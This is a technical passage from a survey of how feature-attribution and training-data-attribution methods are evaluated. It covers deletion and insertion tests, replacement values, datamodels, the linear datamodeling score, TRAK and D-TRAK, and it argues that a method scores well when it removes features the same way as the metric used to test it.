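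The output is sensitive to $x_1$ because the feature has a large weight, but $x_1$ contributes little to the output of 1.6 because its value is small. An evaluator who ran only the first test would report that occlusion is more faithful than the gradient, and one who ran only the second would report the opposite, though neither would have made a mistake.

The same pattern holds when several features change at once. Zeroing a set of features lowers the output of a linear model by the sum of their $w_i x_i$, so the best order for a deletion test ranks features by weight times value. Adding independent zero-mean noise to them changes the output by an average magnitude proportional to $\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$, so the best order ranks features by the absolute value of their weights, whatever the input is.

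### Eight methods, each with its own neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that the same division runs through eight popular methods. They treat each attribution as a simple model $g$, fitted to the complex model $f$ in a neighbourhood of the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \underset{g \in \mathcal{G}}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

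Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of simple models (usually linear), $\xi$ is random noise from a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$, and $\ell$ is a loss that measures how far $g$ is from $f$ on the altered input. LIME is explicitly defined this way. The other methods come from game theory, calculus or attempts to draw cleaner pictures, but each solves the same kind of problem with its own noise and loss.

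| Method | How the noise alters the input | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | Output |
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | Gradient |
| Gradient | Adds Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradient |
| Integrated gradients | Scales the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient |
| Gradient times input | Scales the whole input by a factor very close to 1 | Gradient |
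| LIME | Zeroes random features, favouring inputs close to the original | Output |
| KernelSHAP | Zeroes random features, with Shapley weights | Output |
| Occlusion | Zeroes one feature at a time | Drop in output |

C-LIME is a version of LIME that uses continuous noise, SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and KernelSHAP uses regression to estimate SHAP scores.

The gradient rows follow from one line of algebra. With additive noise and a linear $g$ with weights $w$, the loss is the average squared distance between $w$ and $\nabla f(x_0 + \xi)$. The mean minimises the average squared distance, so $w = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x_0 + \xi)]$, which is SmoothGrad. If the noise multiplies the input instead, the chain rule introduces a factor of $x_0$. The solution is then $w = x_0 \odot \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(\xi x_0)]$, where $\odot$ is the feature-wise product. This is integrated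 gradients with a zero reference.

Yeh and colleagues showed that different perturbations make different attributions optimal for infidelity. Han and colleagues' table shows that most of these methods include a choice of perturbation before anyone picks a metric. On a linear model, the eight methods in the table fall into two groups. C-LIME, SmoothGrad and the gradient return the weights, which are 3 and 1 in the two-feature example. The other five return each weight times its feature's value, which gives 0.6 and 1.0.

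Han and colleagues recommend the first family for continuous data because they think an explanation of a linear model should recover that model. This principle is reasonable, but it favors methods that return weights. Han and colleagues also show that a small change to the loss would make the second family return a linear model's weights.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem covers

From this account they derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let

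$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \ell(f, g, 0, x)$$

be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over the whole input domain $\mathcal{X}$. Take an explanation $g^*$ whose error is at most $\epsilon$ throughout its own neighbourhood. There is then always another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

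To prove it, Han and colleagues find the input $x_{\text{adv}}$ where $g^*$ has its largest error. They define the new neighbourhood as points sampled uniformly along the straight line from $x_0$ to $x_{\text{adv}}$. The largest error in this neighbourhood is at least the error at $x_{\text{adv}}$. Since that is the worst-case error of $g^*$, by definition it cannot be smaller than the best achievable worst-case error.

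So no linear explanation of a non-linear model is accurate in every neighbourhood, and in this sense no method is universally best. The theorem is much less informative about which method wins a particular deletion test. The proof constructs a neighbourhood specifically to make a given explanation fail. $x_{\text{adv}}$ may be far from any input that an evaluator would use, and every other explanation might do just as badly there. The theorem also concerns the size of an approximation error, while a deletion test uses only the order of the features.

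The theorem doesn't cover the two-feature example either. That model is linear, so $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Which method scored best still depended on the perturbation, because weight differs from weight times value.

Han and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about tests. They trained a small neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 measures of a country's population, economy and health, then computed attributions for 100 test points with seven of the eight methods. For each attribution, they took the features with the highest or lowest scores, zeroed them or added Gaussian noise to them, and measured the absolute change in the prediction. This change should be large for the top features and small for the bottom ones.

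LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the test perturbed features with zeros, while SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when it used noise. Han and colleagues found the same pattern for both top and bottom features, on a second dataset about home loans, and for all the models they trained, including plain linear regression. They conclude that the type of perturbation in the test "directly determines explanation method performance".

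The two-feature example is enough to explain the result for the linear models. It probably also explains much of the result for the networks, because linear regression predicted life expectancy almost as accurately as they did. The experiment therefore shows that the swap occurs but gives little idea of how large it would be in an image classifier or a language model.

The result shows that even a loose match between method and metric can help. Integrated gradients scales all features together and never removes one on its own, but it finished in the same group as occlusion when the test used zeros. The five winning methods all measure how the output changes as features move toward zero.

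### Replacement values for images

*Back to the Baseline*, by Picard, Boissin and colleagues, pursues the question for the deletion and insertion metrics. Its first proposition concerns a linear model and a deletion test that replaces features with zero. If the test removes features in the order $u_1, \dots, u_d$, the sum of the outputs along the way is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} f(x^{(i)}) = d \cdot f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{d} (d - i + 1)\, w_{u_i} x_{u_i}$$

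where $x^{(i)}$ is the input after $i$ removals. A feature removed early lowers every later output as well, so the sum is smallest when the features with the largest $w_i x_i$ go first. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all produce this order. RISE belongs in the list because averaging over random masks gives each feature half of its $w_i x_i$ plus a constant. The published proof omits the minus sign, but the conclusion is correct.

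The second proposition replaces zeroing with adding noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 to the feature. Picard and colleagues state that the gradient and SmoothGrad then have the best deletion score, but their definition of the metric implies the opposite. On average, the noise adds half of the feature's weight to the output. Since a lower output gives a better deletion score, the best order starts with the smallest weights.

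In the two-feature example, disturbing $x_1$ first gives average outputs of 3.1 and 3.6, a sum of 6.7. Disturbing $x_2$ first gives 2.1 and 3.6, a sum of 5.7, which is better, although the gradient ranks $x_1$ first. The corollary that extends the result to insertion has the same error. The proposition would hold if the test subtracted the noise. A similar result holds for noise centred on zero if the test measures the size of the change, as Han and colleagues' test did, and the method ranks features by the size of the gradient. The general lesson still holds, because with added noise the best order depends on the weights alone.

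In the experiments, the test replaces pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. For a linear model, replacing a pixel with a random value between 0 and 1 has the same average effect as painting it mid-grey. A deletion score would then favour occlusion or integrated gradients with a grey reference over the gradient. So the propositions explain why the replacement matters in principle, but they don't predict which methods should gain from it in the experiments.

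Those experiments used a ResNet50 image classifier, more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores with different replacements, including black, the average colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and pixels with a scrambled frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods varied greatly with the replacement, both on ResNet50 and on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches. They say the coupling between methods and replacements is much harder to study in deep networks than in linear models, so the reordering alone does not prove that matching methods gained.

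Other work has found the same instability. Rong and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, already treated conflicting rankings among pixel-removal tests as a known problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports results for a model that reads breast MRI scans. The two best deletion scores always belonged to Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with a transformer's attention. Their order depended on how the test replaced the missing regions.

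### Agreement about what counts as absent

A method and a metric that replace features with the same value can also miss the same features. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examine the reference input of integrated gradients in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. With a black reference, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ gives black pixels a score of zero even if they make up the object in the picture.

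In their clearest example, a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is zero. Integrated gradients with a reference of all zeros gives blood sugar no importance, although the reading would be fatal. A deletion test that also replaces features with zero confirms this attribution, because replacing a zero with a zero changes nothing. The method and the metric both treat zero as the absence of a feature, so the test can't reveal that the attribution missed the fatal reading.

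Han and colleagues describe a related failure with periodic functions. If $f(x) = \sin(\pi x)$ and $x = 1$, the output is zero, and it is still zero when $x$ is set to 0. Occlusion therefore assigns the feature zero attribution, and a zeroing test does not detect the error, even though a small change in $x$ would change the output.

Sturmfels and colleagues also tested integrated gradients with several references on 1,000 images that the Inception V4 image classifier had classified correctly. The references included a blurred copy of the image, an image of uniform noise, and samples from the training data. For each reference, they removed the top-ranked pixels, either by painting them the average colour or by blurring them. The uniform-noise and training-data references beat most of the others on both tests. The blurred reference did as well as these two when the test removed pixels by blurring.

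A match between method and metric would produce this pattern, but the evidence is a single comparison of curves. Sturmfels and colleagues asked whether the noise reference would do better in a test that replaces pixels with noise, and whether the training-data reference would do better in a test that pastes in another image. They left both questions for later work.

### How much a shared replacement is worth

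Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ran nearly that experiment, but with Shapley values instead of integrated gradients. They divided images into 25 regions and computed the regions' Shapley values four times, filling in missing regions a different way each time. They then scored each set of Shapley values using all four fill-in methods.

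Their score, the *symmetric relevance gain*, is the area under the output curve when regions are removed starting with the least important, minus the area when they are removed starting with the most important. Random attributions score zero, and the maximum is one. The table shows how far each version of the Shapley values scored above or below the version that matched the test.

| Replacement in the method | Test fills with the average colour | Test fills from a random training image | Test fills with a colour from the same image | Test fills in from surrounding pixels |
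|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0 | −0.065 | −0.007 | −0.070 |
| Random training image | −0.001 | 0 | +0.002 | −0.048 |
| Colour from the same image | −0.011 | −0.061 | 0 | −0.062 |
| Surrounding pixels | −0.044 | −0.072 | −0.036 | 0 |

The matching version came first in three of the four tests and a close second in the other. The matching version again came first in three of four when Blücher and colleagues removed only the most important regions first. The training-image column gives the closest answer to one of Sturmfels and colleagues' questions. A method that fills gaps from training images gains 0.06 to 0.07 when the test also fills them from training images.

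Blücher and colleagues find these results reassuring because even mismatched Shapley values beat every other kind of method. In the test that fills in from surrounding pixels, the matching Shapley values scored 0.47 and the worst mismatched version scored 0.40. The best method outside this family scored 0.35. It was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network's layers without removing anything. The worst mismatch therefore leaves Shapley values ahead, but removes more than half of their 0.12 lead over LRP.

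The mismatched versions still partly match the test. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that the replacement, the masking operation and the step size determine the series of images on which insertion and deletion test a model. Blücher and colleagues changed only the replacement. All their Shapley values still came from masking sets of the same 25 regions that the test masked, whereas LRP scored individual pixels, and they averaged its scores over the regions afterwards. The 0.07 therefore measures only the benefit of sharing a replacement, and the benefit of sharing the whole procedure could be larger.

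However, a method that matches the metric does not always score best. PredDiff removes one region at a time, like occlusion, and fills the gap with values that are plausible given the rest of the image. With the same filling as the test, it scored 0.33, slightly below LRP. Removing regions one at a time misses interactions between them, as occlusion did in the three-word example.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes Value Zeroing, a method that measures how zeroing features changes a language model's prediction, as the theoretical upper bound for deletion and insertion when those metrics track the change in probability. Value Zeroing probably has an advantage there because it removes features in the same way as the metrics. But there is reason to doubt that it is an upper bound, since the effect of removing features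 one by one doesn't determine the best order for removing them together. The paper's evaluation instead tracks how often the predicted class flips, which should weaken the advantage, according to its discussion.

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) introduces RISE+ and Deletion+, versions of RISE and the deletion metric meant to cope better with unnatural images. On a ResNet50, RISE+ improved on RISE by 13.8 per cent under ordinary deletion and by 25.0 per cent under Deletion+. On VGG16, an older classifier, the gains were 6.6 and 15.8 per cent.

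The percentages exaggerate the contrast because scores under Deletion+ are lower to begin with. In absolute terms, the ResNet50 gains were 0.057 and 0.064, and the VGG16 gains were 0.026 and 0.041. RISE+ also improves under the older metric, so the match between method and metric does not fully explain its gains. According to the same paper, the advantage of the corresponding version of occlusion appears mainly under Deletion+.

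### Images the model has never seen

RISE+ and Deletion+ address the problem that Hase and colleagues found with fragments of text. A photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey is *out of distribution*, or unlike anything in the training data. If the model's output falls during a deletion test, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar look of the image. Wang and Wang argue that both contribute to the drop, since deletion often leaves pixels isolated from their neighbours.

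The problem is worse when method and metric remove features in the same way. A method that masks regions runs the model on unusual images, so its scores depend on how the model responds to them. The method then does well on a metric that masks regions in the same way, because its scores predict those responses. For example, occlusion might rank a patch highly because the model responds to a grey square in that position as if it were a checkerboard, and a test with grey squares would also score the patch as important.

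How unfamiliar an altered image is depends on the model as well as on what replaces the removed features. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet50 models with different training. The one trained on heavily altered images still recognised the right class when a flat colour covered much of the picture, while the other quickly lost confidence on the same images.

Some replacements disturb a model so much that the test stops working. In Blücher and colleagues' experiments, random removal quickly destroyed the model's confidence, and random attributions beat established methods. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also finds that existing perturbations often fail to distinguish valid attribution methods from randomly generated maps.

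Insertion appears to be an exception. When Picard and colleagues computed it on the ResNet50 with 11 replacements, the ranking of the methods changed much less than under deletion. Their theory does not explain this difference, because on a linear model insertion should depend on the replacement as much as deletion does.

They found an explanation by measuring how unfamiliar the images were at each step, comparing the network's internal representation of an altered image with its representation of the nearest training image. For each metric, they marked the steps over which it accumulates 80 per cent of its score. Deletion accumulates most of its score early, while the images are still close to natural ones. Insertion begins with an image made up entirely of the replacement and accumulates most of its score on unnatural images.

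All the replacements therefore put the model in a similar position at the start, and insertion gives the highest scores to whichever method gets the model back to familiar images in the fewest steps. Methods can rank consistently on that ability without ranking consistently on faithfulness. On the vision transformer, insertion was less stable. Some of LiMA's large lead on insertion may also come from how classifiers behave when most of the image is hidden.

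### Repairs and their limits

Blücher and colleagues designed the symmetric relevance gain to remedy conflicting rankings. They tested six attribution methods and a random ordering in 40 set-ups, combining five ways of filling removed regions, four numbers of regions and two classifiers. Removing the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. In one comparison of three methods, with the most important regions removed first, integrated gradients ranked first when the test filled gaps from training images and last when it filled them using a diffusion model, which generates realistic images.

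The remedy works by cancelling a term. Let $R$ be the average area under the output curve when the test removes regions at random, and let $M$ and $L$ be the areas when it removes the most and the least important regions first. A good attribution makes $M$ small and $L$ large. Its gains over random removal are $R - M$, which cannot exceed $R$, and $L - R$, which cannot exceed $1 - R$. If the replacement destroys the model's confidence quickly, $R$ is small and even a perfect attribution can show little gain in the first measure. If the replacement is gentle, the second measure has little room. Adding the two gives

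$$(R - M) + (L - R) = L - M$$

so $R$, which depends on the replacement and not on the attribution, drops out. With this score the 40 set-ups produced only seven rankings, and they differed mostly among neighbouring and low-ranked methods.

Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 methods and 10 replacements on a ResNet50 and found the symmetric score as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues had not included replacements that remove enough information. That may be part of the explanation, although in the earlier study, filling gaps from training images had made the model's confidence fall steeply. The number of methods may also matter, since 12 methods form 66 pairs that can swap ranks and six form only 15. The symmetric score reduces the disagreement only in some settings, so the claim that it resolves the problem is too strong.

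The score $L - M$ also doesn't correct for matching. Cancelling $R$ removes the general effect of a replacement on all methods, but in the Shapley table, which uses this score, the method that shares the metric's replacement still has an advantage. If the steps and the removal are the same, $L - M$ is also what Zhou and Shah's search maximises, under the name comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

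Other repairs change what replaces the removed features. A diffusion model can fill missing regions with realistic content, and Blücher and colleagues found that classifiers stayed most confident on these images. With such reliable replacements, the rankings from removing the most important regions first also agreed with one another. The drawback, Sarpong and Commey note, is that filling in plausible values requires a model of how features depend on one another.

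Picard and colleagues object that a realistic filling can put back the feature the test removed. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful attribution highlights the snow and the test deletes it, but the diffusion model fills the gap with more snow because the rest of the image shows a dog in a wintry scene. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the faithful attribution gets a poor score.

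They conclude that a replacement should not depend on the image and should depend on the model. Their own version is an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer, so that the final layer receives no information. They fix the image's frequency amplitudes $r$ at the average for the training data, which keeps it fairly natural, and adjust only the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \underset{\varphi}{\arg\min}\; \left\lVert f_\ell\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

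where $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform. The resulting pictures differ from one model to another. They offer a better compromise than the usual replacements, removing more information while keeping images closer to the training data.

This is progress on the problem of unnatural images, but a better compromise doesn't show that the resulting rankings are correct. The optimisation makes the whole replacement image uninformative to the model, but a patch of it in the middle of a photograph might still be informative. Picard and colleagues also acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. They suggest that attribution methods which mask parts of the input could benefit from their findings. If such a method and the metric used to evaluate it both adopted the new replacement, they would again remove features in the same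 way.

Evaluators can also test with more than one replacement. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a method that optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, and scores it by the difference between those areas. Because such scores depend on the replacement, the paper uses two kinds of perturbation and measures how further choices change the results. The method still optimises the quantity that the test measures, but if it keeps its lead under a perturbation it did not use, that lead cannot be due only to the method and test sharing a replacement.

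## Training-data attribution and scores based on retraining subsets

Training examples are easier to remove than pixels because nothing has to replace them. A training set with one fewer photograph is still an ordinary training set, so an evaluator can measure what that photograph contributed to a classifier by leaving it out and retraining. The obstacle is compute, since every removal requires another round of training. The evaluator must also choose which examples to remove together, and an attribution method and the metric used to evaluate it can be based on the same choice.

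A *training-data attribution* method scores each training example for its contribution to one output of the model, such as the loss on a particular test image. The simplest method is *leave-one-out*, which retrains the model without one example and records the change in that output. *Influence functions* estimate that change from gradients, without retraining. They assume that training has found a unique best set of parameters. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls this assumption unrealistic for neural networks.

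### Fitting and testing on random subsets

*Datamodels*, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, measure the effect of many removals at once. Researchers train many models, each on a random subset of the training set, and record each model's output on a test example $z$. They fit a linear regression that predicts this output from which training examples were in the subset. Each training example's coefficient is its attribution score. LIME does much the same with the words of a sentence, but it only queries a finished model, while a datamodel requires training a new model for every data point in the regression.

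Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) as a general test for training-data attribution. Let $S_i$ be a random subset of the training set, $y_i$ the output on $z$ of a model trained on that subset, and $\tau_k$ the score that an attribution gives training example $k$. The datamodel and the score are then

$$\tau_{\text{DM}} = \underset{\beta}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(y_i - \sum_{k \in S_i}\beta_k\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_k |\beta_k| \qquad \text{(datamodel)}$$

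$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau) = \rho\Big(\Big\{\sum_{k \in S_j}\tau_k\Big\}_{j=1}^{m},\; \{y_j\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big) \qquad \text{(score)}$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation and the $\lambda$ term pushes weak coefficients towards zero. Both formulas add up the scores of the examples in a subset and compare the sum with the output of a model trained on that subset. The datamodel minimises the squared gap between the two, and LDS measures how well their rankings agree. A least-squares fit need not have the highest possible rank correlation, so datamodels do not strictly solve LDS in Zhou and Shah's sense. The match is still very close, and Park and colleagues are open about it. They write that the definition of LDS immediately suggests an "optimal" method, and they call datamodels an "oracle" of sorts.

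In a typical evaluation, each subset contains half of the training data. For *dattri*, a software library and benchmark, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained 100 models per task on random halves, using 50 to compute attributions and 50 to compute LDS. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained on each between 5 and 100 times to average out the effect of random initialisation. Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 models give a stable estimate of LDS, because the score is an average over many test examples. Fitting an accurate datamodel can take tens or hundreds of thousands of models. This difference in compute is the main reason researchers don't use datamodels everywhere.

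*dattri* separates the first 50 models from the last 50, which guards against overfitting. The metric still matches the datamodel's objective, because the new subsets are also random halves of the same training set. The evaluation measures how well summed scores predict outputs on random halves, which is what a datamodel is fit to predict. Testing on another thousand half-size subsets would reveal little about the effect of removing one example from the full training set.

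A method's objective can also match the metric when the method attributes a language model's answer to passages in its prompt. One can delete random subsets of the passages, record how likely the model still is to give its original answer, fit a linear model to the results, and test it on further random deletions. Each subset requires only running the model on a shorter prompt, so a method can fit the tested quantity directly, which is rarely possible when every data point requires training.

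Because the subsets are all the same size, LDS also doesn't change when a constant is added to every training example's score. Adding 10, for example, raises each subset's sum by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. An attribution that scores every example as helpful can therefore have the same LDS as one that scores every example as harmful.

### Two duplicate examples

Suppose two training examples, A and B, are copies of the same photograph, and the model classifies a test image correctly if it has seen at least one of them. The first row of the table shows this case, where an output of 1 means a correct answer. In the second row, each example independently adds half of the output. In the third, the model needs both examples to answer correctly. The linear fit uses all four subsets of A and B and includes a constant.

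| How A and B combine | Output with neither, A, B, both | Linear fit for A, B | Leave-one-out for A, B | Rank correlation: linear fit | Rank correlation: leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.82 | Undefined |
| Each adds half | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both are needed | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

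For the duplicates, the average output is 1 when A is present and 0.5 when it is absent, and the same is true of B, so the linear fit gives each a score of 0.5. (Without a constant, as in Park and colleagues' formula, each would get two thirds, with the same rank correlation.) Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, because removing only one copy doesn't change the output. All its sums are then zero, and a list of identical numbers has no rank correlation with anything, so leave-one-out fails this test completely.

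But if someone deletes A from the full training set, the output stays at 1. Leave-one-out predicts this exactly, while the linear fit predicts a drop of 0.5. If someone deletes both copies, the output drops by 1. The linear fit predicts this drop, while leave-one-out wrongly predicts no change, so each method is accurate for the removals used to define it.

The table simplifies LDS, which uses subsets of a single size. A closer version adds two training examples that have no effect and takes all six pairs of the four examples. The linear fit then has a rank correlation of 0.77, and the correlation for leave-one-out is still undefined.

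Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, provide a formula that connects the two kinds of score. Let $v(S)$ be the output after training on a subset $S$ of $d$ examples. The average effect of adding example $i$, when each of the other examples is present with probability $t$, is

$$g_i(t) = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} t^{|S|}(1-t)^{d-1-|S|}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

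where $N$ is the full training set. At $t = 1$ all the other examples are present, and the formula gives leave-one-out. At $t = \tfrac12$ it gives the *Banzhaf value*, an average over all subsets with equal weight, which is also the coefficient in a linear fit to all subsets. The Shapley value is the average of $g_i(t)$ over all $t$ from 0 to 1.

For the duplicates, $g_A(t) = 1 - t$, since A matters only when B is absent. In a test on subsets holding half the data, the best-fitting score is therefore near 0.5. With 90 per cent of the data in each subset, it is about 0.1, and it falls towards zero, the leave-one-out score, as the subsets approach the full training set. Subset size thus determines which score is optimal, as the distribution of perturbations does in Yeh and colleagues' infidelity metric.

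### What summed scores leave out

The linear fit gives A and B the same scores in all three rows of the table, although the rows describe very different models. Heidari and colleagues prove that a predictor that adds up fixed scores gives each example the same effect regardless of what else is in the training set. Such a predictor cannot represent examples that duplicate one another or that work only in combination. LDS turns every attribution into a predictor of this kind before scoring it, so a method would not score higher for also reporting that A and B were duplicates.

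In the first and third rows, 0.82 is the highest rank correlation that any pair of scores can reach. LDS can therefore be low because the training examples interact strongly, even when no other list of fixed scores would do better.

Heidari and colleagues measured the effect of such interactions in trained networks. They taught small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to chain arithmetic steps such as "add 4, then add 7". The optional training data was divided into 24 groups. Each chain relied on two steps that only these groups taught, and three interchangeable groups taught each step. They trained a model on each of many random selections of groups, then fitted predictors to the results. Their own predictors use tensor networks, which represent interactions among many groups with relatively few parameters. The table includes one of these, the *tensor train*. The first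 two columns show error relative to always predicting the average, which would score about 1. The other errors are in predicted log probability.

| Predictor | New random subsets, after 512 training runs | New random subsets, after 1,024 | Removing all three groups for one step | Removing one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups only | 0.934 | 0.918 | 3.698 | 0.556 |
| Linear datamodel | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.741 | 1.184 |
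| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.395 | 0.559 |

Doubling the number of training runs barely improved the linear datamodel, so its main limitation was its additive form rather than a lack of data. On random subsets, it was clearly more accurate than a predictor that used only the number of groups present. When a single group was missing from the full set, its error was more than twice as large as that predictor's. Both included the same adjustment for the number of groups, so the datamodel's fixed scores caused the extra error. The same mistake appeared in the example of the duplicates, but these results come from real training runs.

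The tensor train's large lead in the first two columns is a matched result, because Heidari and colleagues fitted it to random subsets and tested it on fresh ones. It still led when they removed all the groups for one step, which happens only occasionally in the random subsets. The lead disappeared when they used the predictors to choose three groups to train on. With 1,024 training runs, the tensor train's first choice covered both required steps in eight of ten cases, the same as the linear datamodel, while three older kinds of interaction model did so in all ten. The comparison used a single random seed, but Heidari and colleagues also conclude that better prediction did not consistently lead to better selection.

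Leave-one-out did even worse at selection. In a version with 12 groups, removing any single group changed nothing, so exact leave-one-out scores were all zero. Choosing groups by those scores produced a complete training set in 10 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for the linear datamodel. For picking a small, useful training set, a fit to random subsets is a better guide than leave-one-out, and a metric close to LDS is a reasonable way to compare methods.

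### TRAK, SOURCE and their tests

Park and colleagues introduced LDS in the same paper as their own method, TRAK, and four of the five had also worked on datamodels. They had reasonable objections to the earlier tests. Judging a method by looking at its top-ranked training images is subjective, and two images can look alike even if one didn't influence the model's response to the other. Comparing scores with exact leave-one-out or Shapley values takes too much computation for large models. Tests on practical tasks, such as finding mislabelled data, may depend too much on the details of the task. LDS measures how well a method predicts what a model would do if it were trained on different data, and it works for any kind of model.

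These arguments support a test based on retraining, but they don't show that the test should use random half-size subsets. A leave-one-out score is equally a prediction about training on different data.

TRAK itself does not fit its scores to the outputs of retrained models. For each training example it computes the gradient of the model's output with respect to the network's parameters and compresses the gradient with a random projection. It then treats the network as a logistic regression on these compressed gradients, a simple model for which statisticians already had a good approximation to leave-one-out. For a single trained network, the result has the form

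$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^\top\left(\Phi^\top\Phi\right)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the compressed gradient for the test example, $\Phi$ stacks those of the training examples, and $Q$ is a diagonal matrix containing, for each training example, one minus the model's probability for the correct label. TRAK averages the components of this formula over several trained networks.

TRAK's derivation is therefore closer to leave-one-out than to LDS, and its high LDS does not follow from its definition. Park and colleagues report that it can match datamodels on an image task and a language task while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. This is good evidence that TRAK is a fast substitute for datamodels, but other tests are needed to show whether it is also good at anything else.

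Deng and colleagues evaluated attribution methods on both leave-one-out and LDS. On a logistic regression that classifies handwritten digits, influence functions and TRAK did well on both. On a small neural network trained on the same digits, no method predicted leave-one-out effects well, including TRAK, whose formula approximates leave-one-out. TRAK with 50 models still had the best LDS on that network.

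This failure probably reflects the limitations of the test as much as those of TRAK. Removing one digit out of 5,000 hardly changes a neural network, and random differences between training runs can easily hide the effect. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work that found leave-one-out less informative for such models. Removing half of the data has a much larger effect, which is a practical reason to prefer LDS regardless of any method's objective.

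Their third test has known answers because they deliberately gave some training examples wrong labels. They checked whether each method could find the mislabeled examples by scoring every example's influence on itself. On a larger image classifier, only TRAK did clearly better than chance, so its success extends beyond LDS. Grad-Cos cannot beat chance on this test, however well it works elsewhere, because it measures the angle between two gradients. The angle between a gradient and itself is always zero, so every example gets the same score.

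Bae and colleagues introduced SOURCE, a method that estimates how giving one training example less weight would have changed each stage of training, using six saved copies of the network instead of a record of every step. They evaluated it with LDS and a second test. For each of 100 test examples that the model classified correctly, they removed the training examples that a method ranked as most helpful, retrained, and checked whether the model now got the test example wrong. They report that SOURCE outperformed earlier methods at predicting the effect of removing groups of examples and at finding examples whose removal changes a prediction.

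This second test also removes data and retrains, but unlike LDS, it removes the examples a method selected and keeps most of the training set, so only the top of the ranking matters. A method fitted to random halves is not guaranteed to do well on it. In the duplicates example, removing the two highest-ranked examples would change the prediction if they were A and B. The linear fit ranks them first, while leave-one-out gives them the same scores as useless examples.

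### Design choices that raised the score

A matched metric can also shape a method's design, if researchers try several versions and keep the one that scores best. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) are unusually open about such a case in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*. They wanted to apply TRAK to diffusion models, which learn to predict and remove noise. The natural choice was the gradient of the training loss, which is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. They "fortuitously" noticed that the gradients of other functions gave a higher LDS.

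The researchers tried six alternatives to the training loss on CIFAR-2, a set of small photographs from two classes, and four consistently beat it. One of the four was the squared size of the predicted noise, which ignores the actual noise. With 100 noise levels per image, it raised LDS on held-out images from 19.5 to 30.8 per cent. A different loss, with a firmer theoretical basis, lowered LDS to 9.1 per cent. When they blended the training loss with the new function in different proportions, the blend equivalent to TRAK had the lowest LDS. They chose the squared size and named the resulting method D-TRAK.

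D-TRAK uses a new function that has no theoretical justification, and its developers say they kept it because it scored well. They suggest that the function preserves more information about how the network's predictions depend on its parameters, but they offer no proof. Without the support that a derivation from theory would give it before testing, the case for D-TRAK depends entirely on its results.

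Zheng and colleagues chose the function on CIFAR-2, but it also raised LDS on a larger set of photographs, a set of celebrity faces (CelebA) and two sets of paintings (ArtBench). D-TRAK is therefore unlikely to be just overfitted to CIFAR-2. These results don't show that LDS was the right score for choosing the function, since they were also measured with LDS.

The removal test is more useful for that. For each method, Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 highest-ranked training images, retrained the model, and regenerated 60 images from the same random seeds. If the removed images mattered, the regenerated images should differ more from the originals.

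| Dataset | D-TRAK's gain in LDS (percentage points) | Distance between old and new images: TRAK / D-TRAK | Similarity of old and new images: TRAK / D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 10.2 | 5.90 / 8.97 | 0.943 / 0.881 |
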